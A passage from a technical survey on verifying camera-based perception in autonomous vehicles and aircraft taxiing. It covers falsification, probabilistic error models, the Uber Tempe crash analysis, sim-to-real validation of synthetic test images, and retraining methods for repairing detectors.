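Other candidates were harmless. Runs at 28 mph from 50 m, 24 mph from 35 m and 25 mph from 45 m had robustness values of 9.93, 7.40 and 7.67 respectively. Inception-v3 also missed a car at 4.88 m, although it recognised the cars in similar pictures. The system does not use the classifier at that distance, so the miss had no effect. From 4.88 m, the simulated car crashed at any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, even with perfect perception.

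In a second experiment, a car braked for cows on the road only if a network recognised them, with no radar as a backup. The network classified 95% of its validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues searched directly over the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, without first using the two extreme versions of perception. Most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator led to a collision.

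AlexNet and Inception-v3 are long out of date, but the method needs only a classifier's answers, so it also works with newer ones.

### Errors that persist or flicker

Like any falsification method, this one cannot prove a system safe. Also, in the AlexNet experiment, Dreossi and colleagues paired each starting speed and distance with a single picture, whereas a real camera supplies new images many times a second. They leave video to future work. A misclassification that would cause a crash if it lasted for a second may be harmless if it lasts for only one image.

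The region of uncertainty can also be too small, because perception that is sometimes right can be more dangerous than perception that is always wrong. Suppose a controller brakes only after two camera detections in a row, and switches to a long-range radar when the camera has detected nothing for half a second. If the camera never detects the obstacle, the controller switches to radar early and the car stops in time. If the camera detects the obstacle in every fourth image, the controller neither switches nor brakes, and the car crashes. Because the car stops both with perfect perception and with no camera detections, this scene lies outside the region of uncertainty, and the search would skip it.

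The method also does not estimate the probability of failure. It can show that a dark image of a car in the middle of the road leads to a crash, but not how often such images occur in driving.

### Replacing the network with measured error rates

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates such a probability for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

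They divide the estimates into five positions and three headings, and replace the camera and network with a table of error rates. If $C[s, \hat s]$ is the number of test images in which the true state is $s$ and the network's estimate is $\hat s$, the probability of that estimate is

$$\alpha(s, \hat s) = \frac{C[s, \hat s]}{\sum_{s'} C[s, s']}$$

The 11,108 test images gave these probabilities for the heading:

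| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. At every step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the plane's true state, the controller picks a steering action, and the plane moves. The program PRISM calculates the probability that the plane reaches an error state within a given number of steps. The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

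The first two steps can be worked out by hand from the published tables. The plane starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller has a 26.6% chance of steering right, mainly because the network misclassifies the heading as left. The plane is then to the right of the line and heading right. From there, the controller has a 3.7% chance of steering right again, which takes the plane past the permitted angle. The combined probability is about 1%. The chance of the same error to the left is negligible because the network recognises left headings so well, a difference that its 70% average accuracy for headings does not show.

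Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which checks the network's neuron values for patterns that occurred with large errors on earlier images. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those images was 76%. By the same calculation, the guard lowers the chance of an excessive angle within two steps from 1% to 0.4%.

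### The independence assumption

These probabilities hold only if the images in use resemble the test images and the errors in successive images are independent, given the plane's position and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and say that relaxing it is important future work. If the images are independent, the probability of ten failed checks in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. They take the low probability of aborting as a sign that the guard works well. But if glare from a low sun makes one image fail the check, the next image will probably fail too.

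For the braking car, whether misses are independent across images could change the result greatly. Suppose the detector misses 20% of obstacles at the relevant distances, and the car takes ten images in the second before it has to brake. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing an obstacle in all ten images is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. If another detector has the same recall on single images but always misses a fifth of obstacles because of their colour and always finds the rest, the probability is 20%.

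*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) also analyses TaxiNet but lets the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong. This worst-case analysis covers persistent errors but gives no probability of failure.

### Separate error rates for light and dark

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) removes one source of dependence by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the plane was on the centre line and heading straight, the network got both right in 964 bright images and mistook the heading for left in 44. In dark images, the corresponding counts were 499 and 621. The controller is therefore likely to receive the same wrong estimate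 repeatedly in the dark.

They built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and calculated the probability of leaving the permitted area during two periods of 20 steps. The plane started on the centre line, heading straight, with a probability of at least 90%. The table shows the results for the worst starting conditions that this allows:

| Light in the two periods | Probability of error |
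|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to the earlier method, which used one table of error rates for all images, as if the light on the taxiway could change at every step. This method overstates the risk in steady bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in steady darkness by nearly half. An operator can therefore use a readable condition such as "dark" to decide when not to rely on the system, in addition to using it to describe an error slice.

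To combine periods, Watson and colleagues summarise each one by a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$. $A$ contains the probabilities of moving from each safe state to each other safe state during the period, and $b$ the probabilities of reaching an error. The error probabilities for two periods in a row are

$$b_1 + A_1 b_2$$

The plane either fails in the first period or survives it and fails in the second. Once these summaries exist, trying another order of light and dark takes very little computation.

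The order is often unknown in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore also look for a condition on the plane's possible positions and headings that limits the error probability in each period to $\epsilon$ and still holds afterwards if the plane has not failed. For $k$ periods in any order, the total error probability is then at most

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^k$$

With $\epsilon = 5\%$ and ten periods, the limit is 40%. This can be far above the true value, but it holds for any order of light and dark.

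They also analysed a simulated race car that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. From the worst allowed starting conditions, the car's error probability was 33.8% over four left turns and 6.9% over four right turns. Engineers could use these results to focus on left turns before examining individual sensor readings.

Dividing the data removes only the dependence that the chosen condition explains. The calculation still assumes that errors within the dark images are independent. If a worn centre line causes the network to make errors for a hundred metres, those errors will be related, and the true risk may be higher than the calculated risk.

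### How changing classifications contributed to the Tempe crash

The *Highway Accident Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s), the speed of the car in the braking example.

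The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 m away. It kept detecting something there but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed how the classification and the predicted path changed:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
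| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the vehicle's lane |

Whenever the system changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving sideways. It first treated the newly classified object as stationary. If the label then stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle", the system predicted that the object would travel along its lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of its predictions put her in the automated vehicle's path.

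The delay left too little distance to stop. The system limited its own braking to 7 m/s², at which the vehicle needed about 28 m to stop. The vehicle was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, but only about 22 m away when the system detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the crash.

Two design decisions then made the outcome worse. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the system waited one second before responding to an emergency. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible. The system therefore sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the vehicle was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her. If the system had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the danger, and the brakes had responded at once, the vehicle would have hit her at about 17 mph.

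A test that scored each moment separately would have recorded wrong labels but few missed objects. The sequence of labels mattered more, because the system discarded the object's history each time the label changed. Neither of the methods above would necessarily have found this. A perception model that always gives the same wrong label never causes the system to discard the history, and a Markov chain could include this effect only if its states recorded the history as well as the current position.

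Perception was only part of the cause. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to put only one operator in each vehicle. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with this braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

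Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Neither change requires a more accurate classifier. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own account of a crash it already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians whose classification keeps changing.

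## Whether failures in synthetic images occur in real ones

A failure in a synthetic image can mislead an engineer in three ways. The image may look unlike anything a real camera records, so that the model fails because of the rendering rather than the scene. The image may not show what its label says, in which case the model's output may be correct. Or the image may be realistic and correctly labelled but show something that rarely happens, such as a bus lying on its roof. Each problem needs its own check, since a photorealistic image can still have the wrong label.

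A model that handles a scene in simulation may fail on the same scene on the road, which is more dangerous than failing only in simulation. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap.

### From the simulator to the test track

The most direct check is to rebuild the simulated scene with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. They built a 3D copy of a Californian test site for the simulator LGSVL and wrote the scenario as a Scenic program, which varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before stopping (4 to 7 m) and how long they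 paused (1 to 3 seconds). A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, and the car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to test on the track: two failures (F), three "marginal" passes close to failures in the parameter space (M), and two passes surrounded by other passes (S). They left out a group of failures with long delays because the track equipment could hardly reproduce them. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

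| Case | Closest distance, simulation | Closest distance, track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

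Five of the eight track runs of cases that failed in simulation were unsafe (62.5%), and in one the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs of cases that passed in simulation were safe (93.3%). If the simulated result had no bearing on the real one, a split at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.9%, treating the runs as independent. So the simulation pointed to real danger, but how reliably it does so is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% unsafe rate is 24% to 91%.

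The 93.3% is also less reassuring than it seems, because passes were 49 times as common as failures in the simulation. If both shares held for all 1,294 cases, about five in six of the real failures would come from cases that had passed. This estimate is too high, since Fremont and colleagues deliberately picked marginal cases and one of those produced the one unsafe run. Still, an engineer who takes only the simulated failures to the track may miss most of the real ones. M3's simulated distance was greater than S1's, so the failures of nearby cases were a better warning than distance.

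Fremont and colleagues traced four of the six unsafe runs to planning, mostly to Apollo repeatedly switching between yielding and overtaking. Another resulted from a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. Only the collision resulted from a perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. Apollo also detected obstacles with lidar, not cameras. The experiment is good evidence that simulation can find dangerous situations, but it provides little evidence on whether a detector that fails on a rendered image would also fail on a photograph.

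Part of the gap arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this error, Fremont and colleagues fed the timings measured on the track back into the simulator and ran each case five times. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation in space or time. The real path differed from the simulated ones by 5 to 11 (metres or seconds), while the five simulated paths differed from one another by 1 to 4. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. Track tests are also laborious, as setting up took eight people half a day and about 25 runs took another half day.

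### The same tests on a model car and its digital copy

A smaller vehicle allows many more comparisons. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11 m indoor track and a simulated copy of both. Three neural networks steered from camera images, which the researchers disturbed with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. They drove one lap in each environment for each of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength. They scored every failure by how early it happened and whether the car got back onto the track.

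The score was the same in both environments for 58% of the settings, worse on the real track for 27% and worse in simulation for 15%. Stocco and colleagues also tested adversarial examples in 36 settings, adding a pattern computed to push the steering to one side. The result was the same in both environments in 20 settings and worse in simulation in the other 16. They suggest that real images are noisier, which makes it harder for a finely tuned pattern to take effect. Simulator tests may therefore overestimate the harm from pixel attacks and underestimate the harm from blur or poor light.

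Simulated passes carried over to reality less often in the study by Stocco and colleagues than in the track tests. Of the 86 settings they list as successful in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the real track. Their other counts imply that about nine in ten simulated failures were also failures in reality, though not always equally severe ones. That share is high in large part because the tests were harsh. The real car failed in 72% of all the disturbed settings.

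To decide which of the tests that passed in simulation to repeat on the track, they measured the networks' uncertainty. They switched off random parts of the network, repeated the prediction many times and recorded how much the steering angle varied. Repeating only the tests with above-median uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 hidden failures and skipped 44 of the 86 tests. They estimated that this would save about 13 hours, but at their figure of five minutes per test, 44 tests take less than four hours.

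Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulator and the real track, so some of the differences may come from the training and not from the images. This seriously limits what the comparison shows about rendering. They also found that the steering angles had nearly the same distribution in both environments even though the cars' paths differed, so comparing only the networks' outputs would have made the simulator seem faithful.

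### Finding a simulated scenario in real recordings

Driving companies and researchers have already recorded and labelled many hours of traffic, so the scene an engineer needs may exist. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, use a Scenic program to look for it. The same program that generates scenes in a simulator now serves as a search query. This is a shortened version of one of their examples:

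```
ego = Car on road
other = Car ahead of ego by Range(4, 10)
require not (other in intersection)
```

The query reads the labels of a recording, which give the type, position and heading of every object, together with a map. A recorded scene matches if the program could have generated it. Take a scene with the camera car, one car 7 m ahead of it, another 25 m ahead and a pedestrian:

1. The algorithm assigns each object in the program to a different recorded object of the same type. It assigns `ego` to the camera car and first tries the car 25 m away as `other`.
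2. It checks that the camera car's position lies inside the map's road region and that its heading is the road's direction at that point.
3. It asks whether any distance between 4 and 10 m would put `other` where the label puts it. For the car 25 m away there is none, so the algorithm drops this assignment and tries the car 7 m away, which fits.
4. It checks that car's heading and finally the `require` line. If the car is not in an intersection, the scene matches. The leftover car and the pedestrian make no difference.

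The check uses a solver for equations and inequalities. It handles one feature at a time, because a single formula for the whole program soon becomes too large, but features that depend on the same hidden choice must be checked together. For example, if a program places two cars relative to one random spot on the kerb, the solver must find a single spot consistent with both positions. Real cars rarely face exactly along the road, so several of the programs Kim and colleagues tested let a car's heading vary by up to 15 degrees either way.

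They tried five scenarios on 700 images from nuScenes, a data set recorded partly in Boston, and compared the matches with the images that three people all picked:

| Scenario | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection, facing the car or crossing | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing an intersection | 5 | 7 |
| Car driving against traffic, another within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles each way on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
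| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image the people had agreed on. For the first scenario, it also returned 16 others. Eight were correct matches that the people had overlooked. The other eight, about one in seven of all its matches for that scenario, were false matches because the labels were wrong. Some labels placed a pedestrian in the intersection who was standing on the pavement beside it.

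Cars may still cut in occasionally even if none of the 700 images shows it. At the 95% confidence level, finding no match is compatible with a rate of up to about one image in 230. Kim and colleagues had also removed images with more than four objects, so the counts do not describe Boston traffic as a whole. An empty result is mainly useful for deciding which recordings to collect next.

The matching algorithm ignores any feature that the labels lack, and nuScenes labels don't include car models or colours. The 2019 traffic-island rule applies to one particular car model, so a query with it would return every car at the right distance. An engineer who found no unusual failures among those cars would have tested a broader rule than the original.

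*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to time series. It converts each behaviour in a program into a state machine, which lists the actions possible at every step. In one example, a car follows its lane but changes lane when it comes within a certain distance of a parked car. The program draws that distance from between 1 and 15 m. At 20 m from the parked car, the car can only follow its lane. At 14, 10, 6 and 1.4 m it may do either, because the drawn distance is unknown. A recording with these five distances therefore matches the program if the car follows its lane for two steps, changes lane for two steps and then follows its lane again.

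The query was correct for 16 of 20 short videos, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and nine for Claude 3.5, though these VLMs date from 2024 and also had to identify the objects involved. The query's mistakes again came from incorrect labels. In one case, a prediction model had labelled a left-turning car as turning right. The search slows down as the number of objects grows, because even eight objects can be assigned in 40,320 ways.

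### Comparing failure rates on matched scenes

Neither of the two query papers runs a perception model on the scenes it finds, a step Kim and colleagues call straightforward. Comparing failure rates between simulated and recorded scenes needs some care, because the two sets can contain different distances. The program above draws distances evenly between 4 and 10 m, so a detector that fails exactly when the distance is below 6 m fails on a third of the simulated scenes. Drivers usually leave more room, and perhaps 5% of the recorded matches are that close. The failure rate would then drop from 33% to 5% although the detector behaves identically in both. An engineer has to compare the rates within narrow bands of distance or rebuild each recorded scene in the simulator.

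Rebuilding gives pairs of images that show the same scene. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, base a measure of the gap on such pairs, which they demonstrate on rocks in pictures of lunar terrain. They compare how well a perception model does on the real and the synthetic version of each object. The following invented results for 60 scenes show why the pairing matters:

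| | Fails on real image | Passes on real image |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on simulated image | 5 | 10 |
| Passes on simulated image | 10 | 35 |

The failure rate is 25% in both simulated and real tests, but the simulator predicts individual failures poorly. Only five of the 15 simulated failures recur in the real tests, and 10 of the 45 simulated passes fail there.

Pairs can also correct a simulated failure rate. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses control variates, a method from statistics that combines a few real tests with many simulated ones:

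$$\hat r = \bar r_{\text{pairs}} + c\,(\bar s_{\text{all}} - \bar s_{\text{pairs}})$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average real result, $\bar s$ is the average simulated result, and $c$ is a weight that depends on how closely the two agree. If the paired scenes are harder than usual in simulation, the formula lowers the real estimate to compensate. The variance of the estimate falls by a fraction no larger than the squared correlation between the paired results. In the table above, that is about 1%, so the simulations barely improve the estimate. *Sim2Val* reports squared correlations of 0.52 and 0.57 for two kinds of scene in the nuPlan driving data, which would make the simulations worth running.

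Checking an error slice also involves comparing the detector's failure rate on matching photographs with its rate on other photographs. If the detector fails on 87% of the simulated images, 25% of the matching photographs and 5% of the other photographs, the simulation overestimates the failure rate, but the weakness is real and worth repairing.

### Whether a generated image shows what its label says

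A generative model may leave out the pedestrian that the prompt asked for, and the detector that correctly finds nobody then gets a failure on its record. Let $w$ be the share of images with wrong labels, $f$ the true failure rate, and $g$ the share of wrongly labelled images that count as failures. The apparent failure rate is

$$(1-w)\,f + w\,g$$

Suppose an engineer generates 1,000 images of pedestrians in fog, but 100 of them contain no pedestrian. The detector misses the pedestrian in 18 (2%) of the other 900 images. It correctly reports no pedestrian in 95 of the 100 empty images, but these count as misses because the images were meant to contain one. The measured miss rate is 11.3%, and 84% of the apparent failures are the generator's errors.

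Now suppose the generator makes fewer errors in clear weather, where only 1% of the images lack a pedestrian. With the same detector, the apparent miss rate there is 2.9%. Fog seems to make the detector miss pedestrians almost four times as often, although it doesn't affect the detector's true miss rate.

Most studies ask people to check the synthetic images. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports whether raters think an image still shows the original class, how realistic they find it, and how often they are unsure. It makes sense to measure these separately, because a cartoon of a dog has the right label but is a poor test of a model that uses camera images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) had 364 people rate images that classifiers had misclassified, with two raters per image, and used an obvious question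 to screen out inattentive raters. It did not use automatic validators, because they only check whether an image resembles the training data and can accept a realistic image of a cat labelled "dog". *ImageNet-D* (2024) also used human annotators and control questions, because generators can produce images that do not match the prompted category.

How often editing an image makes its label wrong varies with the content. *DILLEMA* (2025), which alters existing photographs, found that one of 300 edited ImageNet pictures no longer matched its label. On driving images, raters still saw the vehicle in all 24 cases on which they agreed and the road in about 99%. They still saw the pedestrian in 11 of 13 (84.6%). Driving engineers most need the figure for pedestrians, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere between 55% and 98%.

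Raters should look at the reported failures, or at a sample of them if there are too many. In the fog example, a random sample of all images would show 10% wrong labels, which sounds tolerable, but 84% of the reported failures are false. *DiffGAN* (2024) had experts rate a sample of the images that triggered failures, then used bootstrapping, which redraws from the rated images many times, to see how much the valid share varies. If raters found 8 valid images in a sample of 50 of the 113 fog failures, the valid share would be 16%, with a range of roughly 6% to 26%.

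A second model, such as CLIP, can filter the images with less effort. Suppose it removes 80 of the 100 empty fog images and mistakenly removes a tenth of the valid ones. The apparent miss rate falls from 11.3% to 4.2%, which is still about twice the true rate. As with Vendrow and colleagues' filter, the valid images this filter removes may be the difficult ones, which would hide some of the detector's real failures.

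### Reconstructed scenes and driving world models

In neural reconstruction, a network learns a scene's shape and appearance from a real recording and can then render the scene from slightly different viewpoints. Lindström, Hess and Lilja (2024) ran object detectors and a mapping model on real and reconstructed images in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, which they call the first large-scale study of the gap between the two for driving. Adding reconstructed images to the training data made the models more robust to rendering flaws and sometimes improved their results on real data. Two image-similarity scores, FID and LPIPS, were strong indicators of the gap.

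Such scores are convenient because they need no labels, but *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) points out that they measure how similar two images look, not whether a perception model produces the same output for both. It pairs real frames with simulated copies of the same scenes and still finds a considerable visual gap. The two positions are compatible, because a score can rank rendering methods correctly on average and still not reveal that one of them makes a cyclist disappear.

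The gap can also be large outside driving. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) describes a detector of vacuum pump parts trained only on synthetic images. The detector's recall was 98.5% on synthetic test images and 75.5% on real ones, while its precision barely changed. The likely cause is reflections on the metal, which are hard to render. A detector trained on photographs might show a smaller gap.

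Newer work on driving world models compares a planner's output on generated and real video. *WorldLens* (2025) runs the same route planner on a generated video and the corresponding real one and measures how far the planned paths diverge. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar check of its own simulation. After four seconds, the planned positions differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of frames. This agreement is close, but if the planner makes a dangerous decision in 1% of frames, the 1% disagreement could account for all of those decisions.

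Developers also use simulation to compare whole versions of their software. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 review, describes the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is close to +1 if systems that do better in simulation also do better in reality. Xiaomi tested six versions of its driving software in a world model and on real vehicles. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, and says the rankings matched. The minus sign presumably means one score counts good results and the other bad ones. With only six versions, the 95% interval for the −0.88 correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99. A correct ranking would help a developer choose between versions, but it would not show that any particular simulated failure is real.

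Falsification is a harder task for a world model, because the model must generate what would have happened if the car had driven differently, which no recording shows. *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* (2026) tests released models against real lidar measurements and argues that the usual evaluations cannot detect errors in the scene's geometry. These evaluations check whether the camera in the video follows the commanded path, so a model can pass even if the surroundings have the wrong shape. A detector tested on such a video could be shown a car at the wrong distance.

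World models can also add objects. In an example from *SimVTA* (2026), the model Epona draws a vehicle on the right that is not in the scene's layout. If an engineer took the labels from that layout, a correct detection of this vehicle would count as a false positive.

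## Using failure descriptions to repair the model

Once an engineer has confirmed that a failure occurs on real roads, the usual repair is to collect or generate scenes that match the description, add them to the original training images and retrain the model. If the training set already contains many matching examples, giving them more weight may take less work. If the network already computes the features it needs but combines them badly, retraining only its last layer can be enough. If none of this works, the vehicle can stop relying on the model in the conditions where it fails.

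The description alone does not show which repair fits. A detector might miss bicycles partly hidden by a person because the training set has hardly any, or because it has thousands but their errors barely affect the average training loss. Counting the matching training examples is therefore a sensible first step.

### Retraining on counterexamples

In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues tested counterexample-guided data augmentation, which adds only images that the model misread. They trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 random road collages, and it reached 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall on 750 other collages. Then they searched the same generator for failures in four ways: uniform sampling, Halton sampling, the cross-entropy method, and uniform sampling with a minimum distance between counterexamples. Each search collected 1,500 failures, and they added half to the training set and used the other half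 as a test set.

On the failures from uniform sampling, the original detector's precision was only 61.7%. This is compatible with 98.5% on the ordinary test set because misread pictures are rare. The next table shows how much each kind of added data improved the detector, averaged over the four test sets of failures and a mixture of them:

| Added training data | Gain in precision (points) | Gain in recall (points) |
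|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Failures from uniform sampling | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Failures from Halton sampling | 16.1 | 14.6 |
| Failures from the cross-entropy method | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| Failures at a minimum distance | 15.0 | 14.3 |

Standard augmentation here means cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original pictures. The cross-entropy method has a low average gain in recall because recall rose by 21 points on the failures that this method had found, but by less than 4 points on each of the other test sets. Its search stays close to known failures, so the detector was probably trained on too little variety.

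The experiment had no control using 750 fresh random pictures, so we can't tell how much of the extra ten points came from selecting failures. Standard augmentation only altered pictures already in the training set, while the counterexamples also showed new arrangements of cars and roads. Fresh random pictures would also have shown new arrangements, but only about eight of the 750 would have been failures.

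The test sets also favour any retrained detector, because they contain only pictures that the original detector got wrong. It probably got some of them wrong by a small margin, and a detector retrained on the same 1,500 pictures from a different random start would get some of them right. This effect may account for part of every gain in the table.

Dreossi and colleagues also retrained the detector on 250 pictures chosen with an error table. Its precision on the mixed test set was 76.6%, close to the 77.0% it reached with 750 failures from uniform sampling. They present this as an advantage of the error table, but in a separate experiment, 255 failures chosen without one worked about as well as 750. A small number of failures may therefore be enough however an engineer chooses them.

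### Repeating the loop

A repaired detector has new weaknesses, so Dreossi and colleagues repeated the search and the retraining. In every round they tried adding four different amounts of counterexamples, equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the training set, and searched for failures of the best resulting detector. The table shows the precision of the original detector and the best one from each round:

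| Detector | Ordinary test set | Failures of the original | Failures of round 1 | Failures of round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | | |
| Round 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | |
| Round 2 | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| Round 3 | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Precision on the ordinary test set rose in every round, but the third round undid part of an earlier repair. Precision on the original detector's failures fell from 86.5% to 83.8%, even though the training set still included the counterexamples from the first round. With the other three amounts of new data, it fell to between 71% and 75%. An engineer who tested only the latest failures would have missed these drops.

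Finding the failures took about 6 hours in the first search, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They call the growing search time an informal measure of increasing assurance. If each search had to find the same number of failures and tested pictures at the same speed, the failure rate fell by a factor of more than four between the first and third searches. That drop would apply only to pictures from this generator. Dreossi and colleagues used only synthetic data so that training and test pictures came from the same source, and left real photographs to future work.

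### Giving matching examples more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group that makes up 2% of the data has little influence. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because the largest weighted sum puts all the weight on the worst group. In practice, sudden jumps between groups would make training unstable, so the weights change gradually:

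$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_k q_k\,e^{\eta L_k}}$$

Suppose bicycles partly hidden by a person make up 10% of the training bicycles and have a loss of 0.9, while the others have a loss of 0.3. Both groups start with a weight of 0.5. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, the hidden bicycles' weight rises to 0.65 after one update and, if the losses stay the same, to 0.77 after two.

Suppose a change to the network would lower the hidden bicycles' loss to 0.6 but raise the others' to 0.35. Ordinary training would count this as worse, because the average loss would rise from 0.36 to 0.375. GroupDRO would count it as better, because the worst group's loss would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. GroupDRO therefore allows somewhat worse results on easy examples to get better results on hard ones.

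### A test on bicycles

*GH-ESD* used GroupDRO to repair a Faster R-CNN detector that missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. Its VLM scored how well every object in the 3,252 COCO training images with bicycles fitted this description. An image counted as a match if any object scored at least 0.9. Each kind of object then formed two groups, one from matching images and one from the rest. For comparison, *GH-ESD* also fine-tuned the same detector (continued its training) on the same images without group weights.

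| Detector | Mean average precision, bicycles | Mean average recall, bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| GroupDRO with the description | 33.6 | 47.1 |

The five-point gain over plain fine-tuning is large, but the GroupDRO run also used a learning rate five times as high. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's parameters, so some or all of the gain may come from faster training.

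The gradual reweighting can have had only a small effect. The step size $\eta$ was 0.00001, and ten passes through the images in batches of 16 make about 2,000 updates. Even if one of two groups had a loss 1.0 higher than the other throughout, its weight would have risen only from 50% to 50.5%. In effect, the detector trained with fixed, nearly equal weights for all groups. Such weighting can still help a rare group, but testing whether the description mattered would require a run with equal weights and no VLM scores.

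The scores also cover all bicycles, and *GH-ESD* gives no separate result for hidden ones. The experiment therefore shows that the detector improved on bicycles overall, but not that the diagnosed weakness is gone.

### Retraining only the last layer

An image classifier converts an image into a list of features, and its last layer combines these into a decision. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. It may also compute features of the lung but give them too little weight. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data can correct the weights quickly.

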